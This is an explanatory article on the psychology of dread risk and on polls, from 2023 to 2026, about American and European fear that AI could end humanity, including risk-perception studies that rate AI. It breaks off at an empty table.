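# Public fear of AI catastrophe and the psychology of dread risk

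## How psychologists measure dread, and what it predicts about AI

Public fear of AI catastrophe is the worry, among people outside the field, that artificial intelligence could kill on a mass scale or end humanity. Pollsters have asked about it since 2023, and the share of people who express it ranges from a few percent to nearly three quarters, depending on the question. Psychologists had already spent decades studying why people fear some hazards far more than the death toll would suggest and tolerate others that kill steadily. Nuclear power, for example, often feels more dangerous than driving, though cars kill many more people every year. This research offers a way to examine whether AI catastrophe is one of the hazards that people dread.

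In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to infer "acceptable" risk from economic data, assuming that society had already found a near-optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people tolerate roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards they do not choose, such as food preservatives. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount how doubts about Starr's assumptions led to the simpler idea of asking people. In the resulting method, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on the same scales, and researchers use statistics to find the few dimensions behind the ratings.

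### Nine scales, two factors

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) recruited 76 participants through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. They gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged the benefits of each item and others its risk of death, and all said how much safer it would have to be for them to find the risk acceptable.

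Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. Five covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how precisely the people exposed know the risk, how precisely scientists know it, and whether skill or care can avert the harm. The other four covered whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

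Nine numbers per hazard are hard to think about, and many of them repeat one another. Factor analysis is a way of finding the repetition. Take four invented hazards and four of the scales, with 7 as the worrying end of each:

| Invented hazard | Kills many at once | Gut-level dread | Fatal | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

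If you know that hazard A kills many people at once, you can guess its next two ratings, because any two of the first three columns correlate at about 0.95 or more. A single number for each hazard, here the average (6.3 for A and B, 1.7 for C and D), therefore keeps nearly all the information in those columns. That number is the hazard's score on a factor. Newness barely correlates with the other columns, so it needs a separate factor.

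Real ratings are messier, so analysts use a weighted sum instead of a plain average. A scale's "loading" is its correlation with the factor. The average of the squared loadings across all the scales is the share of the total variation in the ratings that the factor explains.

In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues found that two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation across their nine scales. One factor combined control and voluntariness with newness and ignorance, and the other, which became the dread factor, mainly reflected the likelihood of death. Later studies divided the traits differently. Their dread factor groups hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and frightening, while their unknown factor groups those seen as new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood.

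In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic plotted 81 hazards on a map with the two factors as its axes. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both. Slovic and colleagues had found that the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier laypeople judged it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Experts' judgments of risk followed expected annual deaths much more closely.

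When researchers asked laypeople to estimate annual deaths, their answers were somewhat similar to the technical estimates, so that difference shouldn't be put down to ignorance. When asked about "risk", people also considered the potential for disaster and the threat to future generations. Perceived risk, meaning how risky people judge something to be, can therefore be high even when the same people give the hazard a low probability. Any survey about AI extinction has to ask about perceived risk and probability separately.

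Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study almost 40 years later with as few changes as possible. They recruited 75 participants online from across the United States in August 2013. The 30 items fell in much the same order of perceived risk as before (a rank correlation of 0.83), and two factors again explained most of the variation. Dread's share rose from 21% to 37%, while the unknown factor's share fell from 59% to 47%. Nuclear power, once an outlier on both factors, dropped to tenth of 30 on the unknown factor but still had the highest mean rating for gut-level dread.

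Two less-quoted results from the replication matter for extending the theory to AI. First, at a given level of dread, participants judged the more unknown items *less* risky, so we can't assume that AI frightens people just because it is new and obscure. Second, perceived risk no longer correlated reliably with the wish to reduce it. The correlations were 0.66 to 0.75 in 1978 but 0.25 and 0.19 in 2013, too weak to distinguish from zero with 30 items. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average found that level of risk about acceptable.

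The strength of this evidence is unclear. Both samples were small, and Oregon League members differ from paid online workers, so some of the apparent change may reflect who answered. Both analyses also rely on group averages, which hide disagreement between individuals. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised this criticism against the whole paradigm.

### Gigerenzer's dread risk

Slovic often called his first factor "dread risk". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the phrase more narrowly, for a low-probability event that kills many people at once. He studies what people do to avoid such events and how the avoidance harms them.

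Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, tested the idea on the attacks of September 11, 2001. Americans flew less and drove more afterwards. Airline passenger miles in October 2001 were 20% lower than a year earlier. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving happens, had been growing by about 1% a year, but grew by 5.2% in the last three months of 2001. Fatal crashes then stayed above their five-year baseline for twelve months, with a total of 1,505 extra crashes. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four planes.

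Gigerenzer called the figure an estimate, since a study without an experiment cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, new airport security made flying slower, which could have led people to drive even if they weren't afraid to fly. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, Kuss questioned the earlier, three-month version of the analysis because national totals cannot show that the people who gave up flying were the people who died on the road.

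*Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that Spaniards avoided trains after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, but highway traffic fell and no extra road deaths followed. In the United States, by contrast, road deaths rose when people avoided flying after the September 11 attacks. Gigerenzer suggests that the outcome differed because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism.

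People can dread something that is not a dread risk in Gigerenzer's sense. Surgery had the second-highest rating for gut-level dread in the 2013 replication, but it doesn't meet his definition because it kills patients one at a time. His definition also requires low probability, while the dread factor assumes nothing about probability. Informed people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so calling it a dread risk in his sense takes a side in that dispute. Below, "dread factor" means the dimension in the ratings, and "dread risk" means Gigerenzer's kind of event.

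### "AI" as two hazards

The table below gives hypothetical ratings of two items, "AI ends humanity" and "using a chatbot", on the nine scales. These ratings come from argument rather than a survey. The nuclear power column gives the mean ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected. The first five scales belong mainly to the dread factor and the last four to the unknown factor.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | AI ends humanity | Using a chatbot |
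|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 7 | 2 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 1 | 6 |
| One death at a time to many at once | 6.0 | 7 | 1 |
| Common to dread | 5.3 | 6 | 2 |
| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | 5.7 | 7 | 2 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Known to not known, by those exposed | 3.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Known to not known, by science | 2.5 | 6 | 4 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 2 | 2 |

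Extinction by definition kills everyone. Almost nobody would choose to risk it, and no personal skill or care would protect anyone from it. Experts disagree about the odds, and laypeople have little besides expert opinion to judge by. A chatbot user, by contrast, chooses to open the program, can check an answer or close the window, and faces harms such as bad advice or dependence that build up slowly and affect one person at a time. The technology is equally new in both cases.

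The two hazards differ by an average of five points on the dread scales and one point on the unknown scales. On Slovic's map, they would be close together on the unknown axis and at opposite ends of the dread axis. A survey question that just says "AI" could therefore measure feelings about either hazard, and a person can use a chatbot every day and dread extinction without inconsistency.

The score for gut-level dread is less certain than the others because it depends on how people feel at the thought of AI extinction, which no one can determine by argument. Someone who finds the idea too far-fetched to picture might well answer 2.

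### What should follow, if the theory fits

Risk analysts used to model the social cost of an accident that kills $N$ people as $N^a$, usually with $a$ above 1, so that one accident with a hundred deaths counts for more than a hundred accidents with one death each. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths and, by the estimates of the time, few if any later cancers. Under the model, its social cost should have been close to zero, but the accident shook the entire nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues proposed that people had taken it as a sign of worse to come. An incident or warning that changes how people see a hazard in this way is called a signal event. For AI, an open letter from prominent scientists could be a signal event, as could an accident.

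If the public dreads AI catastrophe in the way it has dreaded reactor accidents, the following should hold:

1. People report high worry about it when someone asks, higher than the probability they give it would suggest.
2. They want strict regulation. The handgun result of 2013 makes this less certain than the earlier studies implied.
3. Worry jumps after signal events, including ones that hurt few people or none.
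4. Some people go to costly lengths to avoid the danger.

Avoidance that requires sacrifice is the hardest of these to test. Someone afraid of flying can drive instead, but no individual can avoid human extinction, and giving up chatbots would avoid a different hazard. Researchers can look only for indirect signs, such as support for a pause in AI development that would reduce economic growth, or a change of career. The Madrid case shows that behaviour depends on the available substitutes, so a lack of visible avoidance would be weak evidence against dread.

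There is also a respectable case for expecting low public concern about AI catastrophe. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that the public usually worries more than experts about salient risks that people have experienced, but less than experts about rare catastrophic ones. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each have reason to deplete it. Societies can learn from experience to act together against that, according to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a lecture summary from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, but they cannot learn from experience of extinction. If Wiener is right, AI catastrophe should get too little attention, because people judge danger partly by how easily examples come to mind, and there are no examples of AI catastrophe.

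People have not experienced an AI catastrophe, so their fear of one may come partly from fiction. The historian Spencer Weart noticed that scenarios of nuclear disaster repeat much older plots about magicians and alchemists who release powers they cannot control, as Crease (2010) explains in *Nuclear fear revisited*. The same argument applies easily to AI. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers wipe out humanity. He wrote it before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. On this view, people place AI high on the dread factor partly because they already know such stories and fit AI into them.

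That plausibly explains which AI catastrophe people picture, since a robot revolt has a plot, unlike a slow loss of human oversight. It explains much less well how frightened people are at a given time, because the stories hardly change from year to year. Weart found that nuclear fear declined after 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, even though the old plots were all still in circulation. He credited both the easing of the Cold War and the accident itself, which had silenced the industry's utopian promises and brought in more caution. His finding also limits what a signal event can prove, because a jump in fear need not last. The age of a story also has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

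Wiener's prediction and the psychometric one concern different measurements, so they conflict less than they seem to. Someone asked to rate extinction on a seven-point scale has just been reminded of it, and can give it a 7 after years of never thinking about it. Wiener's argument is more about salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people say matter most to them. The fair way to test it is to ask people an open question about what worries them, without mentioning AI.

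## What opinion polls have found since 2023

Most pollsters who study fear of AI catastrophe name the danger and then ask people how they feel about it. Only a few have also asked how the issue ranks against others. The polling company YouGov has the longest record. Since April 2023, it has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will cause the end of the human race.

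### The same question over three years

| Survey dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| March 31 – April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* shows the low point. YouGov (2025) found that concern was still only 37% in March 2025, before it rose to 43% in June. YouGov (2026) found 45% in spring 2026. The smaller surveys have margins of error of three or four points, so the fall and recovery are probably real, but the last two-point rise could easily be noise. The switch from surveying adults to surveying adult citizens should matter little because the two groups mostly overlap.

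Concern in spring 2026 was no higher than three years earlier, even though AI had improved greatly. The first surveys in YouGov's series came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. The letter may have raised concern for a while, which would fit Spencer Weart's finding that nuclear fear faded. But the series has no data on how worried people were before the letter.

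Liberals and conservatives have also diverged, which the national figure doesn't show. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Roughly a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so a 19-point rise among them would add about five points to the national figure if nobody else changed their mind. The traits of the hazard can't explain the split, since liberals and conservatives face the same one. Politics probably explains part of it, since President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk.

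Using AI doesn't seem to make people less afraid of it either. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain part of this difference, because 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that people fear AI mainly because it is unfamiliar.

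### Does the question create the concern?

YouGov's first poll drew criticism on social media and in the press. Respondents had just read a question about the proposed pause that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". They then rated their concern about AI ending the human race, but could not say whether they thought this was possible.

YouGov ran the second April poll to deal with these problems. Respondents first said how likely humanity was to end from any cause, and later how likely AI was to end it. The 10% who called that impossible skipped the question about concern. AI also appeared alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and the pause question came afterwards. The share who were concerned about AI was again 46%.

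The retest largely resolves the complaint about the earlier questions. It is less conclusive about the wording, because YouGov changed several things at once, and a series of questions about extinction could alarm people as much as a letter about AI. Another result from the same poll suggests that naming a cause increases concern. Before the poll mentioned any specific cause, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general. Later, 46% were concerned about extinction by AI and 66% about extinction by nuclear weapons. Anyone worried about extinction from a specific cause should also be worried about extinction in general, so the general figure should have been the highest. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it.

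In March 2026 YouGov asked the same question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. Nuclear weapons are a technology, so the figure should have been at least as high as the 66% of 2023, unless fear of them had fallen sharply. More likely, respondents didn't stop to think of technologies that might qualify, which they don't have to do when the question names AI.

The "concerned" total also combines strong and mild answers. In spring 2026, 18% were very concerned about extinction and 27% were somewhat concerned. The same survey covered 15 other possible effects of AI and showed each respondent ten of them. The share who were very concerned ranged from 37% for the reinforcement of societal biases, twice the figure for extinction, to 63% for misleading deepfakes. When YouGov asked people to choose words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23%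 "scared". The question was about AI in general, so the answers don't rule out gut-level dread of a catastrophe, but they don't suggest that the possibility of one dominates most people's feelings about AI.

### How the wording moves the result

Other pollsters have worded the question differently and found very different totals. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates stricter AI policy, commissioned a YouGov poll of voters. In WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans agreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yahoo and YouGov asked in October 2025 whether AI was likely to destroy humanity. Jain (2026) presented a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

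Two more polls followed in September 2026. Politico polled 2,064 adults on how great the risk was, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered concern about human survival, trust and regulation.

| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | AI *could* eventually pose a threat to humanity's existence | 76% |
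| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | *Concerned* that future AI *could* potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | September 2026 | At least a *moderate risk* that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is *likely* to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | *Concerned* that AI *will* cause the end of the human race | 45% |
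| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is *likely* | 27% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | AI is one of my *top two issues* | 6% |

In surveys YouGov conducted in 2023, 76% of voters agreed that AI "could pose a threat", while 46% of adults were concerned that it "will cause the end" of humanity. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance should agree with the first statement, because "could" requires only that a threat be possible. The difference between sampling voters and sampling adults is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap on its own.

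The apparent change in opinion depends on which polls are compared. Quinnipiac's 73% suggests a 28-point rise in six months when compared with YouGov's 45% from April 2026, but no change in three years when compared with the 76% from 2023, which came from a more similar question. Part of the 28-point gap also comes from how many people were undecided. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among those who took a side, the figures are about 54% and 74%, which reduces the gap to 20 points.

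When people say they are "concerned", their answer reflects both how likely they think a catastrophe is and how severe they think it would be, much as perceived risk does. The word "risk" in Politico's poll is ambiguous in the same way. In that poll, 17% of respondents called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, but one respondent could take "moderate" to mean a 5% chance and another a 50% chance.

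"Likely" is the poll wording closest to a probability, yet 53% called catastrophe likely in Yahoo's poll and 27% did in The Argument's. The possible explanations are guesses. The Argument asked about extinction, while Yahoo asked about AI destroying humanity, which some people may take to include the collapse of society. The Argument also polled registered voters, who tend to be older than the adult population, and older people worried less in YouGov's 2023 poll. Differences in the answer options could also matter. Headlines add to the confusion over wording. Jain's title describes voters as thinking AI "could" end humanity, although the 27% called extinction likely.

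YouGov's second 2023 poll asked about both concern and likelihood, so it comes closest to testing whether people worry about AI catastrophe more than their estimate of its probability would suggest. For AI, 46% were concerned and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The figures were 66% and 70% for nuclear weapons, and 42% and 62% for an act of God. AI is the only one of these three that more people were concerned about than thought likely, but the two-point difference is too small to mean much. The comparison is also crude, because "somewhat concerned" and "somewhat likely" are not on the same scale. A proper test would collect a numerical probability and a rating of worry from each person.

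### Likely extinction, low priority

The last row of the table measures salience, and its results fit well with Jonathan Wiener's prediction that the public neglects rare catastrophes. In The Argument's survey, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, while only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. So roughly 7% of voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else, a difference that rounding could explain. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no bearing on whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

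Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. In most industries, voters in the survey opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the harm becomes real, and compares it with abortion. Before *Roe v. Wade* was overturned, polls gave little indication of how badly its end would hurt Republicans.

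The "don't care" in Jain's title is an overstatement, though. Voters can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two, and someone who expects extinction in 80 years can reasonably put this year's rent first. Some may also think that no politician can do anything about the risk of extinction. The survey does show that we can infer very little about political pressure from a high figure for belief in extinction.

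### AI against other threats

When people compare dangers, AI falls well behind nuclear war. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, AI ranked fifth in concern among nine possible causes of extinction, after nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). The same year, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans which cause was most likely, and 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

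In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likely causes. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and robots or AI (16%). The 16% for AI is not directly comparable with the earlier 4%, because people could pick more causes this time and the lists of options differed. On average they named about two causes each, and AI received around 8% of all picks, which may still be an increase.

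When a poll limits how many options respondents can pick, AI's share also depends on the other options, so AI can rank low even when people worry about it a lot. Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats did (18% to 12%). But 56% of Democrats used one of their picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left fewer Democratic picks for AI.

In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023), the psychologist David Mandel used public data from forecasters and opinion surveys to argue that people see a greater risk of catastrophe or extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI) than from other existential threats. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Mandel also argued that the perceived risk from AGI had risen faster over the previous year than the perceived risk from nuclear war or climate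 change.

Part of the disagreement may come from who answered and what they had in mind. Forecasters give probabilities for defined events and often follow AI closely, while a member of the public who hears "AI" may think of a chatbot. For the American public, the ranking polls are better evidence because they ask the same people about AI and other threats in the same question. The steep rise in concern didn't last in the American polls either, and by late 2024 concern had dropped ten points in YouGov's series.

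People can also consider AI risk a priority without ranking it first. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 70% of voters agreed. A respondent could agree while thinking nuclear war ten times likelier than an AI catastrophe.

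### Concern about daily life

Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. News coverage often cites the results as evidence of growing fear of AI. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the "more concerned" group grew from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Almost all of the growth came between 2022 and 2023, when the figure jumped from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

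Someone can choose "more concerned" because of deepfakes, cheating at school or a threatened job, without believing that AI could kill anyone. Jobs are clearly part of the general concern, as Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports growing worry about job losses alongside it. Pew's figure for general concern barely changed between 2023 and 2024, while concern about extinction in YouGov's surveys fell from 46% to 36%.

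### After the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a long essay urging leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal. If these warnings were a signal event, worry about catastrophe should have risen sharply.

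Politico's interviews took place between September 13 and 15, days after the resignation. Belief in the risk was widespread, but a single survey can't show a sudden increase, and seeing a "moderate" risk is milder than the terror in Landymore's title. Quinnipiac also gave no earlier figure to compare with its 73%.

Quinnipiac repeated one question, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected more harm in March, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, 53% did. The warnings evidently didn't make people more pessimistic about AI in their daily lives. But the warnings were about human survival, so the flat result is weak evidence against a jump in fear of catastrophe.

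Other polls point the opposite way. In interviews from September 18 to 21 for YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing worry after the same week of warnings. Both cover AI's risks or effects broadly rather than extinction specifically. The 19-point rise among liberals is on the extinction question itself, but it is measured from 2023, so much of it could have come before September. A short-term rise in general worry looks likely, but a jump in fear of extinction remains unproven.

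In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) still found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Most Americans also distrust the people giving the warnings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of respondents to Politico's poll thought that leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, and only 26% attributed the warnings to marketing. These views are compatible, because a person who thinks company leaders sincerely expect a catastrophe, and sees them building the technology anyway, has good reason not to trust them.

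Support for restraint is high, as the dread theory predicts. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Since 25% were not concerned about human survival, at least 11% wanted the standards without having that concern. People may also want them because they worry about fraud or jobs, or distrust the companies.

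How far people want to restrict AI development depends on the options a poll offers. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included the open letter's case, and 60% when it also included the critics' case, so the arguments made little difference. In 2026 Politico asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing for the sake of its benefits, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac included slowing down as an option, 47% chose it and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it.

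## Where AI falls when people rate it on risk scales

Polls measure how worried people are about AI, but not which of its traits worry them. Ratings on the nine scales of the psychometric paradigm can help identify those traits. Some of the larger studies of AI describe their method as "psychometric" without using any of these scales, so a study with that label may not have measured dread.

### A thousand hazards, rated before ChatGPT

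The largest collection of ratings is the Basel Risk Norms, which Hussain, Mata and Wulff introduced in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024). It covers 1,004 words and short phrases that people could plausibly see as risks, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. One group of 2,360 people rated 20 items each on the nine standard scales, and another 1,506 people rated 100 items each from −100 (safe) to 100 (risky). Each item has about 47 ratings per scale and 150 ratings of riskiness.

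Hussain and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. The first component resembled the dread factor. It reflected ratings of fatality and gut-level dread, and it had a correlation of 0.82 with riskiness. The second component did not reproduce the unknown factor. It explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth, and some scales that should have defined it, such as newness, were at least as closely tied to the first component. Two factors had seemed a natural way to describe 30 hazards, but one large dimension and several small ones fit the 1,004 hazards better.

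The nine scales can also group differently when people rate a single hazard. In *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which covers American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, catastrophic impact, dread and fatality always stayed together, as did the two scales for whether the public and scientists understand the risk. But control and voluntariness split off into a third factor for half of the hazards. If the same happens with AI, people could see it as uncontrollable without dreading it.

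The most useful numbers in the Basel data would be the ratings for AI alongside those for nuclear energy, but the text of the article gives neither. The ratings are also old, since Hussain and colleagues finished collecting data on October 10, 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and ratings of a hazard can change. Wong and Yang (2023) report in *Risk Perception of the COVID-19 Vaccines* that Americans rated vaccination low on both dread and unknown risk in the original studies, but higher on both by 2016. The Basel item was also just the phrase "artificial intelligence", which respondents could have taken to mean a chatbot or an AI takeover.

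### Generative AI among digital threats

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the two factors to AI after ChatGPT's release. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on overall risk and on nine scales. They defined generative AI as technology that creates content such as text and images, and gave ChatGPT as an example. The two-factor model fitted the answers acceptably. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows.

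| Hazard | Risk | Dread factor | Unknown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI scored highest on the unknown factor by almost a full point, yet participants rated it the second least risky of the seven. Credential theft scored nearly the same as generative AI on dread but 2.4 points higher on risk. People in the 2013 replication also judged the more unknown items less risky at a given level of dread.

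The hypothetical chatbot ratings in the first section average 4.75 on the unknown scales and 1.8 on the dread scales. The Italian workers' ratings were close to the first average but far higher than the second. Part of the gap in dread may come from a change to the questions. On the classic scale, participants rate whether a hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Carbone and colleagues asked whether few or many people are exposed to it, and a participant could answer "many" for generative AI without expecting anyone to die.

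### Sjöberg's objection and the problem of averages

In the Italian sample, people who gave generative AI a higher dread score also tended to think it riskier. The correlation was 0.47, which means dread accounted for 22% of the variation in perceived risk. The unknown factor accounted for almost none of it, with a correlation of −0.05.

In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. He also argued that novelty matters little and that dread is a weak predictor that researchers have measured badly. The many successful replications did not persuade him, because almost all of them used the same method and could repeat the same mistake.

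But Hussain and colleagues used the nine scales to explain 81.8% of the variation in riskiness. They and Sjöberg can both be right, because averaging many people's answers removes most of the variation Sjöberg had in mind.

Suppose that the average dread ratings of different hazards typically lie 1 point from their overall mean, and that one person's rating of a hazard typically lies 2 points from that hazard's average. Suppose the same is true of riskiness. Average riskiness follows average dread exactly, but whether someone dreads a hazard more than other people do has no bearing on how risky they find it. If researchers average the answers of $n$ people for each hazard, the correlation between dread and riskiness is

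$$r = \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 2^2/n}$$

The $1^2$ stands for the differences between hazards, and $2^2/n$ for the personal differences that are left after averaging.

| People averaged per hazard | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 86% |

People's opinions are the same in the first row and the last, but averaging cancels out their disagreements. In this invented case, dread explains 86% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards and none of the disagreement between people about the same hazard.

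The Basel result shows that the nine scales are very good at predicting which hazards people find risky on average. Hussain and colleagues checked the predictions on hazards they had left out when fitting the model. The result doesn't explain why one person fears AI and another doesn't, and they list the reliance on aggregate data among the study's limitations. For example, the split between liberals and conservatives over extinction is a difference between people, so the 81.8% doesn't explain it.

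The nine scales don't fully explain even the average ratings. When Hussain and colleagues added data on the words that people associate with each item, the variation explained rose to 91.0%. Part of the improvement came from emotional associations and from how common or familiar a word is. The 22% from Italy probably understates how much dread affects individuals' ratings, because someone who answers 4 today might answer 5 next week, and no theory of risk can explain that part of the variation.

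### Ratings of AI catastrophe without a dread scale

The Italian workers rated AI on dread scales but were not asked about catastrophe. A German survey by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, did include catastrophe. The researchers say they built on Slovic's psychometric model, but they asked about risk and benefit and left out dread, control and newness. Their 1,100 participants came from an online panel and resembled the German population in age, gender and education. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years and showed each person a random 15, so each scenario received about 230 ratings. Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to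 a scale from −100 to 100.

Across the 71 scenario averages, benefit and risk together explained 96.4% of the variation in overall value. Ten extra points of benefit went with about seven more points of value (weight 0.710), and ten extra points of risk with about five fewer (weight −0.504). Gabbiadini et al. (2024) likewise describe the perceived social risk and social value of AI as two opposed dimensions. Neither pair corresponds to dread and the unknown. The 96.4% fit is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who dislikes a scenario will probably rate it as risky, useless and negative in quick succession.

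In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2025), the same team compared these Germans with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. This time they averaged each person's ratings on each question over the scenarios they had seen. Risk and benefit then explained 82% of the differences in value among the public and 55% among the experts. The experts gave risk about half as much weight as the public did (−0.195 against −0.361), while the weights for benefit were fairly close (0.623 and 0.703).

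The list included several catastrophes. A positive number for likelihood means that people leaned towards expecting the scenario.

| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: public / experts | Personal risk: public / experts | Overall value: public / experts |
|---|---|---|---|
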